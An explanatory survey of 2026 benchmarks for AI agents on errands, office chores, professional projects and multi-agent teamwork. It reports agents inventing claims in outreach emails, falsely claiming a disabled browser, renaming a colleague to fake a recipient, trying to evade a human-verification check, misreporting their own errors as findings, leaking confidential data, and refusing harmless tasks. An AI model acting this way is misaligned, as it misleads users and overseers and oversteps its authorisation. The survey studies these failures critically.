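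In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had private files. Some agents shared a goal, such as compiling a legal document from files that several of them held. Others had partly or wholly opposed interests, like a buyer and a seller.

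Agents could look up which other agents were available, but whether they contacted them depended mostly on how the task was worded. They asked for missing documents when the instructions named the documents and who had them, but otherwise they often didn't contact anyone. One agent preparing an antitrust analysis wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because the report was "not provided", although an agent it had never contacted had the file.

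No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about what a partner had found or could access. One agent claimed it couldn't use the web because its browser was disabled, even though it could have fetched pages from the command line. When false reports like this went unchallenged, the other agents stopped trying too. The same weakness had let o3's contact list spread through the Village more than a year and several model generations earlier.

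Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a team is only as reliable as its least reliable member, but it can be even less reliable. If a task requires correct information from three agents that are independently right 99, 99 and 90 percent of the time, the team will have everything right only 88 percent of the time.

The scenarios were meant to expose problems, so they don't show how often agents would fail in ordinary use, and no people were tested for comparison. Separating the agents' files also made some claims hard to check, but people often have the same difficulty when another company tells them a document doesn't exist.

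### Large projects and the role of a shared check

Some teams of agents have completed work far larger than anything in these benchmarks. Oxford e-Research Centre's *MondAI Roundup* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used 16 agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote all 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000. In July 2026, about 50 agent workflows ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had organised themselves during a test.

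These cases are hard to explain if agents are generally unable to coordinate. Agents may work well together when they share an automatic way to check whether their combined work is right. C compilers are unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the same program through an established compiler and compare the results. In a port, the original software shows what the new version should do.

Such a check can replace much of the communication between agents. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs (16 × 15 / 2), and any pair might have incompatible assumptions. If every agent can run the same tests on the combined code, each can find out that something is broken without knowing what the other 15 assumed. But in CooperBench, the agents couldn't see the merged program or the tests. A test of the default setting would have revealed the Jinja error immediately.

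A shared check doesn't by itself explain when teams do better than single agents. Finance teams did much better even when nobody compared their answers, so a check isn't always necessary if the work divides cleanly. Nor is a check always enough, since teams did worse than single agents on both SWE-bench Verified, where agents could run tests, and PlanCraft, where they could all see the state of the game. The results fit better with the explanation that teams help when dividing the work saves more effort than coordinating it takes. A shared check makes coordination easier, but it can't make a three-step task worth dividing among three agents.

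The two software projects are also weak evidence about the benefits of using a team. Neither compared the team with a single agent on the same budget, which might have produced similar software more slowly. People chose both projects and may have put a lot of work into preparing them. We also hear more about large projects that succeed than about those that fail. And a shared check can miss problems it doesn't test for, as METR found when reviewers rejected patches that had passed every automatic test.

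*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text agents processed while building web applications. The amount per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. The total kept growing as more agents joined. The study didn't measure the quality of the applications, so it doesn't show that eight is the best team size.

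CooperBench could test this explanation more directly. Researchers could let both agents merge their code at any time and run a shared set of tests on it, then compare the results with those of a single agent that has the same tests. If the gap nearly disappeared, the missing check would be a better explanation than the lack of "social intelligence" that Khatua and colleagues propose. However, the later version of their study lists trouble using version control, the software for tracking and combining changes, among the agents' main failures, which is a reason to expect part of the gap to remain even when agents have access to each other's work.

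### Working with people

Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents need the same abilities to work with people as with each other, but their experiments don't test this. A person may be an easier partner than another agent, because people ask questions when a message is unclear and notice some of the agent's mistakes. People can also be harder to work with, because they are slow to reply and know many things they never write down.

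The Village offers some evidence about how much people's help matters, though not from a controlled comparison. While people could join the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 and held their event in the park. After the organisers closed the chat, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment, and one of their blogs gained 98 subscribers in a week. People's help was not essential for every goal. But the goals and the models had also changed, so we can't tell how much difference that help made.

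The agents' dealings with outsiders went worse. While promoting an online game and a tool for finding welfare benefits, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities, and only a few dozen reached a real address. When the organisers asked for acts of kindness over the holidays, the agents sent thank-you emails that some recipients regarded as spam. In the experiment with 39 participants, the organisers had to step in to keep the agents from misleading people about payment and ethical approval. The experiment also lacked a control group.

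A benchmark that counted emails sent or participants recruited would have recorded some of this as success. Shekkizhar and colleagues found the same problem in their more formal tests. An agent could deliver a correct document but leak its client's confidential information, so they scored each agent's conduct separately from the result. Agents also altered instructions when they passed work on. They could leave out a client's price limit or a requirement to ask for approval, and the next agent would then do something the client had never authorised.

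These studies show how agents treat people as an audience or as clients, but there is less evidence about how well agents share work with a person as equals. Khatua and colleagues note that existing tests of human-agent teams let the person settle disagreements. That resembles how many people use agents today, but it leaves the hardest part of coordination to the human. A test closer to CooperBench would give one feature to a person and the other to an agent, then compare their results with those of a pair of people and a pair of agents on the same tasks.

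## Errands, office chores and common sense

People leave out most of the instructions when they send someone on an errand. They ask for a dinner booking without saying that the restaurant has to be open, or for help with an invoice without saying that it should be paid only once. The person running the errand fills in these constraints, works out which ones matter that day, and notices when something looks wrong. Most adults do this with so little effort that the errand seems easy, but an agent has to do it from whatever files and messages it can find.

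A question that spread online in 2026 shows how a model can miss an unstated constraint. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Chatbots often recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Current models probably get this right most of the time, since the best ones correctly answer nearly all the similar questions on Humanity's First Exam. Models may also have learned the answer from posts about the question.

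Errands are harder than the riddle because an agent planning somebody's afternoon would have to notice, without being asked, that the plan leaves the car behind.

Agents also fail at errands for reasons unrelated to common sense. An agent may misread the screen or click in the wrong place, or a website may block it. In other cases, the agent has everything it needs but judges wrongly what to do. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures.

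### A hundred everyday requests

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks. The tasks were based on the most common kinds of request among about 10.5 million that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. GPT-6.1 Sol turned these into short scenarios, and developers built a workspace for each one, with a median of 188 files such as emails, receipts, calendar exports and saved web pages. Some files were out of date, and some workspaces contained phishing emails.

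In one task, a user called Zainab wants a single dinner suggestion for that evening, a note on the near misses, and the names of the files the agent used to determine the budget and timing. A web page saved in May lists one bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private event. A Thai restaurant has a free table, but at its more distant branch. The service charge puts a third restaurant over budget. One guest can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8.45. One restaurant meets all the conditions, and she already has a booking there.

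Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, because passing required meeting all nine of the task's criteria. Of the rest, 331 failed only because the note didn't name every required file. Zainab had asked for the files, so this is a real omission, but she would still have had a suitable dinner.

The full study covered 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination. One model could not run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 runs. The last column of the table shows the scores when Koc and colleagues removed the requirement to name sources.

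| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | One attempt, sources not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 70.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 31.9% |

The last column better reflects how often the errand itself went well. GPT-6 Astra would score 74.7 percent if Koc and colleagues also removed the criteria about outdated information, but doing an errand well includes noticing that a listing is old. GPT-6 Astra's failures were concentrated in particular tasks, as Claude's were on the Mac chores. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded three times in a row on only 24 percent of them.

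Koc and colleagues report no success rate for people, so these scores don't show how far agents are behind a human assistant, who might also forget to name a file. The study also didn't test the companies' consumer assistants in their own software, as UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* points out.

The choice of harness explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained 95.7 percent. The very weak models in the comparison inflate the model's share. Among the five best models, the harness explained 16.5 percent and the model 65.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 percent in a harness called Pi but 55.4 percent in Claude Code. All five harnesses let the model read files and run commands. Claude's score on the Mac chores nearly doubled when it gained that kind of access, so a harness probably matters most when it changes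 what the model can do.

### The school pick-up and the duplicate payment

More than half of ShellBench's criteria concern safety, in the broad sense of avoiding harmful or forbidden steps. In one task, for example, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but must not mention the entry in its reply to the clinic. Agents broke at least one safety criterion in 15.7 percent of all runs and in 9.9 percent of the runs that met every correctness criterion.

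In one task, a child needs collecting from school between 3.45 and 4.10 pm, on a day when the user may also have a work call. The agent has to either make sure somebody will collect the child, with a backup arranged in time, or advise against taking the call. It did neither in 422 of 531 attempts (79.5 percent).

An answer fails if it never mentions the pick-up, or if it mentions it but arranges no backup. News reports that described this as agents failing to take the pick-up into account were therefore only partly right. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that several of the most-failed safety criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. That seems fair for this errand, because leaving the child out of a plan can have the same result as getting the time wrong.

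The 79.5 percent also covers all 12 models, including weak ones. Only 109 attempts passed across the whole group. The three leading models made 135 attempts between them and could account for most of those passes, so we can't tell from the figure how often the best agents forget a pick-up.

The duplicate-payment task is clearer evidence of bad judgement because an agent can't fail the task's main safety criterion by leaving something out. The agent has to reconcile a company's freight charges and recommend what to pay. In 214 of 531 attempts (40.3 percent), agents recommended a duplicate payment, a wrong total, or a payment for May that included June's charges.

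GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks behind these figures, and programs graded the other ten. To check the model's grading, human graders assessed a sample of individual criteria without seeing its verdicts. The model's verdicts matched theirs on 250 of 278 criteria (89.9 percent). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75.

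The judge was more reliable when it passed a criterion than when it failed one. Human graders confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A single wrong fail can make an otherwise good attempt fail, so the pass rates may be somewhat too low. On the safety criteria, the graders confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, agents really failed about 7 percent of the safety criteria, close to the 6 percent the judge reported. The judge's wrong passes and wrong fails would roughly cancel out, which makes the overall safety results more trustworthy than any single verdict.

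Koc and colleagues give a single agreement figure for all the models, so we can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own answers more leniently. The top three models are only 1.1 points apart, so a slight bias could change their order, but it couldn't easily explain why even the best of them failed more than a third of attempts.

### Errands on live websites

ShellBench tests agents on files and simulated applications, while *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on real websites. Its 153 tasks, published in April, span 144 sites and include ordering groceries, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The agent fills in the real forms, and the benchmark's software blocks the final request before it can place an order or send an application. A person had first completed every task, in a median time of under four and a half minutes.

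Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5 percent. Neurohive's *ClawBench* puts agents' scores on established web and computer tests at 65 to 75 percent. Many of those tests ask the agent to look something up or to use an unchanging copy of a website, so part of the drop comes from the different kind of task.

Grading explains little of the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the runs and also scored highest, but human reviewers passed only slightly more runs than it did, 34.6 percent of Claude's and 8.5 percent of GPT-5.4's.

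To see what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs. Some runs had more than one problem.

| Problem | Runs | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bot detection blocked the agent | 8 | Access |
| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 | Unclear |
| It got stuck at a log-in or sign-up page | 5 | Access, at least in part |
| It chose the wrong product | 4 | Mostly judgement |
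| It repeated actions endlessly on a changing page | 3 | Perception or judgement |
| It invented details for a form | 2 | Judgement |

These counts allow a rough estimate of how much bot detection lowered Claude's score. If it caused 8 in 26 of all Claude's failures, it blocked about 31 of the 153 runs. Claude succeeded in 51 of the other 122, or 42 percent. If the blocked runs would otherwise have gone as well as the rest, bot detection accounts for about nine of the 32 to 42 points that separate Claude's score from 65 to 75 percent. Even if every blocked run would have succeeded, Claude would have scored only 54 percent. The sample is small and may not be representative, but it suggests that bot detection explains a substantial part of the drop, though not most of it.

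The effect of the harness is harder to estimate because all eight models used the same one, OpenClaw. Agents typed unnaturally and barely moved the mouse, which can reveal that a visitor isn't human. Each run also began with a fresh browser profile, without the saved log-ins a person's browser would have. Some of the access problems may therefore come from the set-up rather than the model.

GPT-5.4 scored 6.5 percent mainly because it often gave up. In its median run it made four tool calls and sent no web requests, so in at least half of its runs it apparently never opened a page. Zhang and colleagues mention that some agents refused harmless tasks because of safety policies, but they don't establish how often GPT-5.4 quit for that reason. The same model completed most of the Mac chores in OpenClaw, which is evidence that it can generally use the harness.

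TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard, which uses a newer set of 130 tasks, provides better evidence about mistakes in the errand itself. In May 2026, it showed that a model called Owl Alpha had sent the right kind of final request in 63 tasks, but with the right content in only 24 of them. Access problems can't explain the other 39, because the agent had reached the point of submitting something. Some may be premature requests with empty fields, which Zhang and colleagues saw in the original test.

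The labels for wrong choices should be read with some caution. In one food order, the user asked for one 20-piece box of McNuggets and Claude chose it, but the judge objected that Claude hadn't chosen two 10-piece boxes, apparently because the human reference order contained those. The order would have failed anyway, since Claude never completed the checkout. The judge also passed a run in which Claude invented a phone number for a form on the Make-A-Wish charity's site.

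### Full completion and partial credit

Office chores take longer than most errands, and more can change while the agent does them. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to follow a guide, find the right amounts among receipts and bank records, recover the employee's details from an older report, react to an email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

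The benchmark checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task and reports two scores. The full-completion score is the share of tasks in which the agent gets everything right. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, averaged over all tasks. The table shows the best runs of the three leading models in June 2026.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
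|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

A partial-credit score can't be converted into a full-completion score, or the reverse, because the relationship depends on how an agent's mistakes are spread across tasks. An agent that finishes 19 percent of its tasks and achieves nothing on the rest scores 19 percent on both measures. An agent with a 94 percent chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints also finishes 19 percent of its tasks (0.94²⁷), but it earns 94 percent partial credit. The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but clearly behind on full completion.

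Partial credit also doesn't measure usefulness. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 43 percent of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish, but an expense claim with only most of the fields filled in still won't be reimbursed. A person can reuse more of the work if the mistakes are easy to find, but neither score measures how easy they are to find.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on the original OSWorld, which gives no partial credit, so that score should be compared with the 20.6 percent on the new tasks without partial credit, not the 54.8 percent with it. The drop reflects tasks that are both harder and much longer, since the original ones took people about two minutes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the new tasks that take people under 45 minutes and none of those that take longer than 163 minutes.

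If the two benchmarks were otherwise alike, these models' 50 percent horizon for computer use would be between two and 45 minutes. METR's estimates for the spring of 2025 were around one or two minutes. Agents may have become much better at operating a computer and still be unable to finish most chores that take an afternoon. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

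### Pop-ups, waiting and a robot with butter

Many of the best-known examples of agents failing at simple things come from two 2025 tests. One of them, TheAgentCompany, gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software firm with 17 simulated colleagues. According to PYMNTS's *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?*, agents had trouble closing a pop-up window and waiting ten minutes before escalating an issue. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24 percent of the tasks.

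By the middle of that year, Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 33.1 percent, according to Xataka's *Tenemos un gran problema con los agentes de IA*. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. A program that checked only the recipient's name might have counted this as a success.

These failures had different causes. Failing to close a pop-up is mostly a problem with seeing and clicking, while renaming a colleague is bad judgement. Failing to wait may be due to the harness rather than the model, because an agent can return to a problem ten minutes later only if its harness keeps track of time and starts the agent again.

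Later tests suggest that agents have improved more at basic clicking than at waiting. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on the original OSWorld, which would be hard for an agent that couldn't deal with ordinary windows. But on the ten *OSWorld 2.0* tasks where the situation changes midway, such as when a new message arrives, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned only 45 to 46 percent partial credit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that leading systems completed about one in four tasks on a 2026 UC Berkeley benchmark that uses professionals' real assignments. None of these tests repeats TheAgentCompany's tasks, so a lower score in 2026 doesn't mean that agents got worse.

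The other test, Butter-Bench, put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner in an office. Its developer, Andon Labs, split the request to "pass the butter" into six tasks, such as working out which delivered package probably contained butter (Jacobs, *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*). The models gave simple commands, such as to rotate or drive to a given point, so they didn't need fine motor control. People completed 95 percent of the tasks, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent.

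One 2025 model turned the robot in circles without getting anywhere. Another from that year, with a low battery and a faulty charging dock, produced long monologues about its own existence instead of a solution. ShellBench and *OSWorld 2.0* take place on a computer, so their results don't show whether newer models have closed the gap with people in a real room.

### Perception, access and judgement

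The obvious weakness of agents that use a screen was once perception, especially inaccurate clicking. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes simple tasks in a single phone app as close to solved for specialised agents. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes its low scores to lost constraints, missed messages and skipped checks rather than poor control of the screen. This slightly understates the role of screen control for Claude Opus 4.7, which earned only 43.9 percent partial credit on tasks that need visual precision, no better than on tasks that change midway.

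An agent's access to a website depends on other people's decisions. The owner may want to keep automated visitors out, and a model that reasons better won't necessarily get in. Access can also improve suddenly if the owner admits agents or the user logs in first. A trend line based on models' abilities can't predict either change.

Agents still need judgement to decide what to do when a website blocks them. When GLM-5 met a human-verification check on the property site Zillow, it correctly recognised the check and spent many turns trying to get round it. It then moved to another property site, although the user had asked for Zillow, and submitted nothing there either. A sensible assistant would have told the user about the problem and asked for help.

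ShellBench comes closest to testing judgement alone, since its agents can read the files directly and no website blocks them. But its failures aren't all of one kind. Some runs ended without any files, including 18.9 percent of those by Meta's Muse Wonder Full in Claude Code, which looks more like a technical problem than a lack of common sense. *UniClawBench* groups 400 tasks by the ability they need and runs the models in several harnesses to try to separate such causes.

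Agents sometimes notice a problem and carry on anyway. During an audio task in *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of recordings anyway, and filled the disk. Better visual perception wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already read the number. Agents in the study spent less than 7 percent of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

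In other cases, the agent fails because it doesn't check what has already been done. *ClawForge* (2026) tests seven models on command-line chores that begin with existing work, which may be unfinished or wrong. When the chore was to resume an interrupted job, success ranged from 17 to 90 percent, depending largely on whether the model inspected that work before acting. A harness could include an instruction to look first, so part of what seems to be a lack of common sense may be a missing habit. But when agents had to replace something that was in the wrong state, all seven models scored below 17 percent.

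## Office projects and freelance work done to a professional standard

A budget, a slide deck or a legal memo has to meet many requirements at once, and one bad mistake can make a client send it back. An agent can therefore meet most requirements and still produce little work that a client would accept. If a piece of work has 20 requirements and the agent has a 95 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 in only about 36 percent of cases (0.95²⁰).

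| Chance of meeting each criterion | All 20 criteria met | All 150 criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | practically zero |
| 95% | 36% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 82% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% |

If an agent's chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria rises from 90 to 99 percent, a score that gives credit for each criterion goes up by nine points, while a score that requires all 20 goes up by about 70. In real work the criteria aren't independent. One wrong figure in a spreadsheet can also spoil a chart and a conclusion, so mistakes cluster, and more deliverables are free of them than this calculation predicts.

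The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* (April 2026) describes BankerToolBench, which has 100 tasks and about 150 criteria per deliverable. The tasks take a junior investment banker five hours on average. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, met just over half of the criteria. It met every criterion marked as critical on only 2 percent of tasks, and the bankers considered no output from any model ready to send to a client.

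Strict scores also magnify grading errors. An AI grader checked the criteria and agreed with human reviewers 88.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other. If it wrongly failed 11.8 percent of the criteria a deliverable had met, a perfect deliverable with 20 critical criteria would pass only 8 percent of the time. The 2 percent may be too low, but grading errors can't explain why the bankers themselves found nothing they could send.

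Work that isn't ready to send can still save time. The bankers thought 13 percent of the outputs needed light edits, 19 percent needed moderate edits, 41 percent needed a major rework, and 27 percent were unusable. Suppose that, on a five-hour task, outputs in these four groups save four hours, two and a half hours, half an hour and nothing, before subtracting half an hour to check each one. The average saving would then be about 40 minutes, or 14 percent. These hours are invented, but they show how a tool that never finishes a job could still be worth using, though the benefit would be much smaller than "met just over half of the criteria" suggests.

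### Epoch AI's own staff tasks

Epoch AI has an advantage over most benchmark developers when it tests models on its own employees' tasks, because it knows what work it would accept. In the trial that Hong reported in November 2026, none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. An earlier round, in October, shows in more detail how models fall short. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in that round, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles, planning research projects, coding and data analysis.

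Each task had a rubric listing the items on which Epoch would judge a human employee's work. A model's score was the share of items it met, and 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

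The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

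The second mistake is more serious for an employer. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but a reader of the experiment's results would have to check the settings to learn that the main finding was false. The rubric score doesn't reflect this difference unless the items carry different weights. Hong and colleagues also warn that models may be meeting the easier items, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that models are 65 percent of the way to automating the work.

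The sample is only eleven tasks. If they count equally, a single task can move a model's average by up to nine points, so the tie at 65 percent is weak evidence of which of the two leaders is better. Epoch's staff judged the work on their own tasks. They know the house style, so they are good judges of whether Epoch could use the work, but another organisation might have accepted some of what they rejected. A small research institute's work also isn't typical of office work.

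Epoch left out a chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could already do, which lowered the model's average only slightly. Including it as a twelfth task, with a score of 100 percent, would have raised the average from 65 percent to 68.

The results agree reasonably well with the ECI about which models are best, since the two leaders of the October round were also at or near the top of the index, but the two have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on the software-engineering part of the index. The index ranks models, but no score on it corresponds to work an employer would accept.

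Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had seen the same kind of failure in February 2026, when he tested models on his own job. Epoch AI reports that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine but had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The article saved him no time, although it would have earned credit on a rubric for everything it got right.

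Mollick gives a more favourable account of Claude Fable 5.2. He told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

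The model did a lot of competent work from one short request, which is hard to reconcile with the view that agents can manage only small, well-specified tasks. But Mollick let it choose the business, so it could pick one that suited its abilities, and a plan isn't evidence that the business will make money. Epoch's designers and researchers, by contrast, wanted a particular result, and the models had to work out what it was.

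### Four projects and thousands of messages

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a larger test of whether agents can find out what a piece of work requires. It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The agent has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations from information spread over nearly 2,000 files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Some of the sources contradict each other.

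Graders check each deliverable against a list of yes-or-no criteria. They also compare it with another model's work on the same task, judging the quality of the analysis and the presentation separately. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria.

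At an average of $31 per task, each deliverable with no faults cost roughly $1,000 in computing. The cheapest model cost about four cents per task, but none of the cheapest models came close to the leading models' results.

The launch results include no score for people, so we don't know how often an experienced consultant would meet every criterion, including those hidden in old messages. The test is easier than a real project in one respect, because agents start each task without their own earlier submissions, so a mistake in week one can't damage their work in week four. Coding agents scored much lower when they had to build on their own changes.

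Weaker models most often failed by missing relevant files, submitting something unusable or submitting nothing. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* says that stronger models "fail more quietly". They usually produced a proper deliverable but left out a requirement from the task or a source file. Incorrect analysis and formatting errors were common at every level.

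Failures that are hard to notice make it harder to save time with a higher-scoring model. A manager notices an empty file in seconds, but somebody can find a missing requirement only if they already know about it or read the same messages the agent read. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining one may take longer to find.

Searching through files is only part of the difficulty. The strongest group of models passed about 55 percent of the criteria that needed only the prompt, and about 40 percent of those that needed five or more files. These models therefore failed almost half of the criteria even when the prompt contained all the information they needed.

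Models that looked at their finished work tended to present it better. Claude Fable 5 inspected an image of its work 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once in ten tasks and often submitted files it had never looked at. The models differ in many other ways, so these checks may not be the reason for the better presentation, but an instruction to check the final pages would be easy to add to a harness.

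The table shows each model's rating at its best setting on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* in early November 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models have since topped the leaderboard.

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,813 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,800 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1,729 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,675 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,669 |

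These are Elo ratings, which come from chess and express how often one competitor should beat another. In an ordinary Elo system, Claude Sonnet 5.5's 144-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 would mean that it wins about 70 percent of comparisons. The conversion is approximate here because the rating also includes the share of criteria met. The top two are too close to rank, because each has a margin of error of about 12 points.

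The ranking differs from the ECI, where Claude Fable 5.1 was only a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 in October. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI. Elo ratings only compare models with each other, so they show that the newest models do better work than Claude Fable 5.1, but not whether the share of faultless deliverables has risen from 3 percent to 5 percent or to 50 percent.

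### Agents' Last Exam and partial credit

Yiyou Sun and colleagues at UC Berkeley built Agents' Last Exam to test predictions that agents would overtake people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), more than 250 industry experts helped create over 1,000 tasks, each of which must have verifiable results. The tasks span 55 fields from the US government's classification of occupations, excluding physical work. They cover a much broader range of work than Epoch's staff tasks or AA-Briefcase.

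PYMNTS reported that the leading agents completed about one task in four. On the hardest tier, the combinations of model and harness that the researchers tried fully completed an average of less than 1 percent of tasks. The College Fix gives an average of 2.6 percent for the hardest tasks, perhaps because it covers a different set of models or tasks. Either way, the overall score of one in four depends heavily on how many of the hardest tasks are included.

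Later announcements use a more generous measure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that OpenAI's November results for this benchmark count partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the original figure of one in four. Those results include GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.2-point gain over its predecessor.

OpenAI also reported a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5 percent of the estimated cost. The scores cover slightly different tasks, because the leaderboard left out nine of the 122 for Claude after a fallback model worked on them. This probably didn't decide the result, since Claude would have needed to score about 75 points higher on those nine than on the other 113 to close the gap. The cost comparison is less even, because OpenAI ran Claude at maximum effort and its own model one setting lower.

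### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of 240 projects that clients had already bought on the freelance market. Together, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. The work includes architecture, 3D design, video animation, game development and data analysis.

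The agent receives the project and produces everything the client ordered. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good. The last column of the table converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Agent | Reported | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
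| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The first two results come from Jones (2025), *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, and the others come from the Center for AI Safety. The Decoder reports a slightly higher rate for Claude Fable 5, 16.1 percent. With 38 successes in 240 projects, sampling error alone gives a range of about 11 to 21 percent, still far above the 2.5 percent of eight months earlier.

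Many of the early failures were basic. Tech Brew (2025) reports that agents handed in corrupt or empty files, left out parts of the order, or did shoddy and inconsistent work. Bing Liu, research director at Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, said agents did well at writing reports and solving software problems. They had more trouble with complicated tools, ambiguous briefs and long tasks.

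Even skilled people shouldn't be expected to score 100 percent. If two equally good freelancers did every project, and evaluators always preferred one version, each freelancer would win half the time. Ties would raise that figure, so 15.8 percent may be best compared with a rate somewhere between 50 and 100 percent. The evaluation can also be stricter than the market, because a client might accept a slightly worse logo for a hundredth of the price.

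The name "automation rate" also overstates what the index measures. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness but don't think a high score would mean agents could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree with them on what they want, and adjust when they change their minds.

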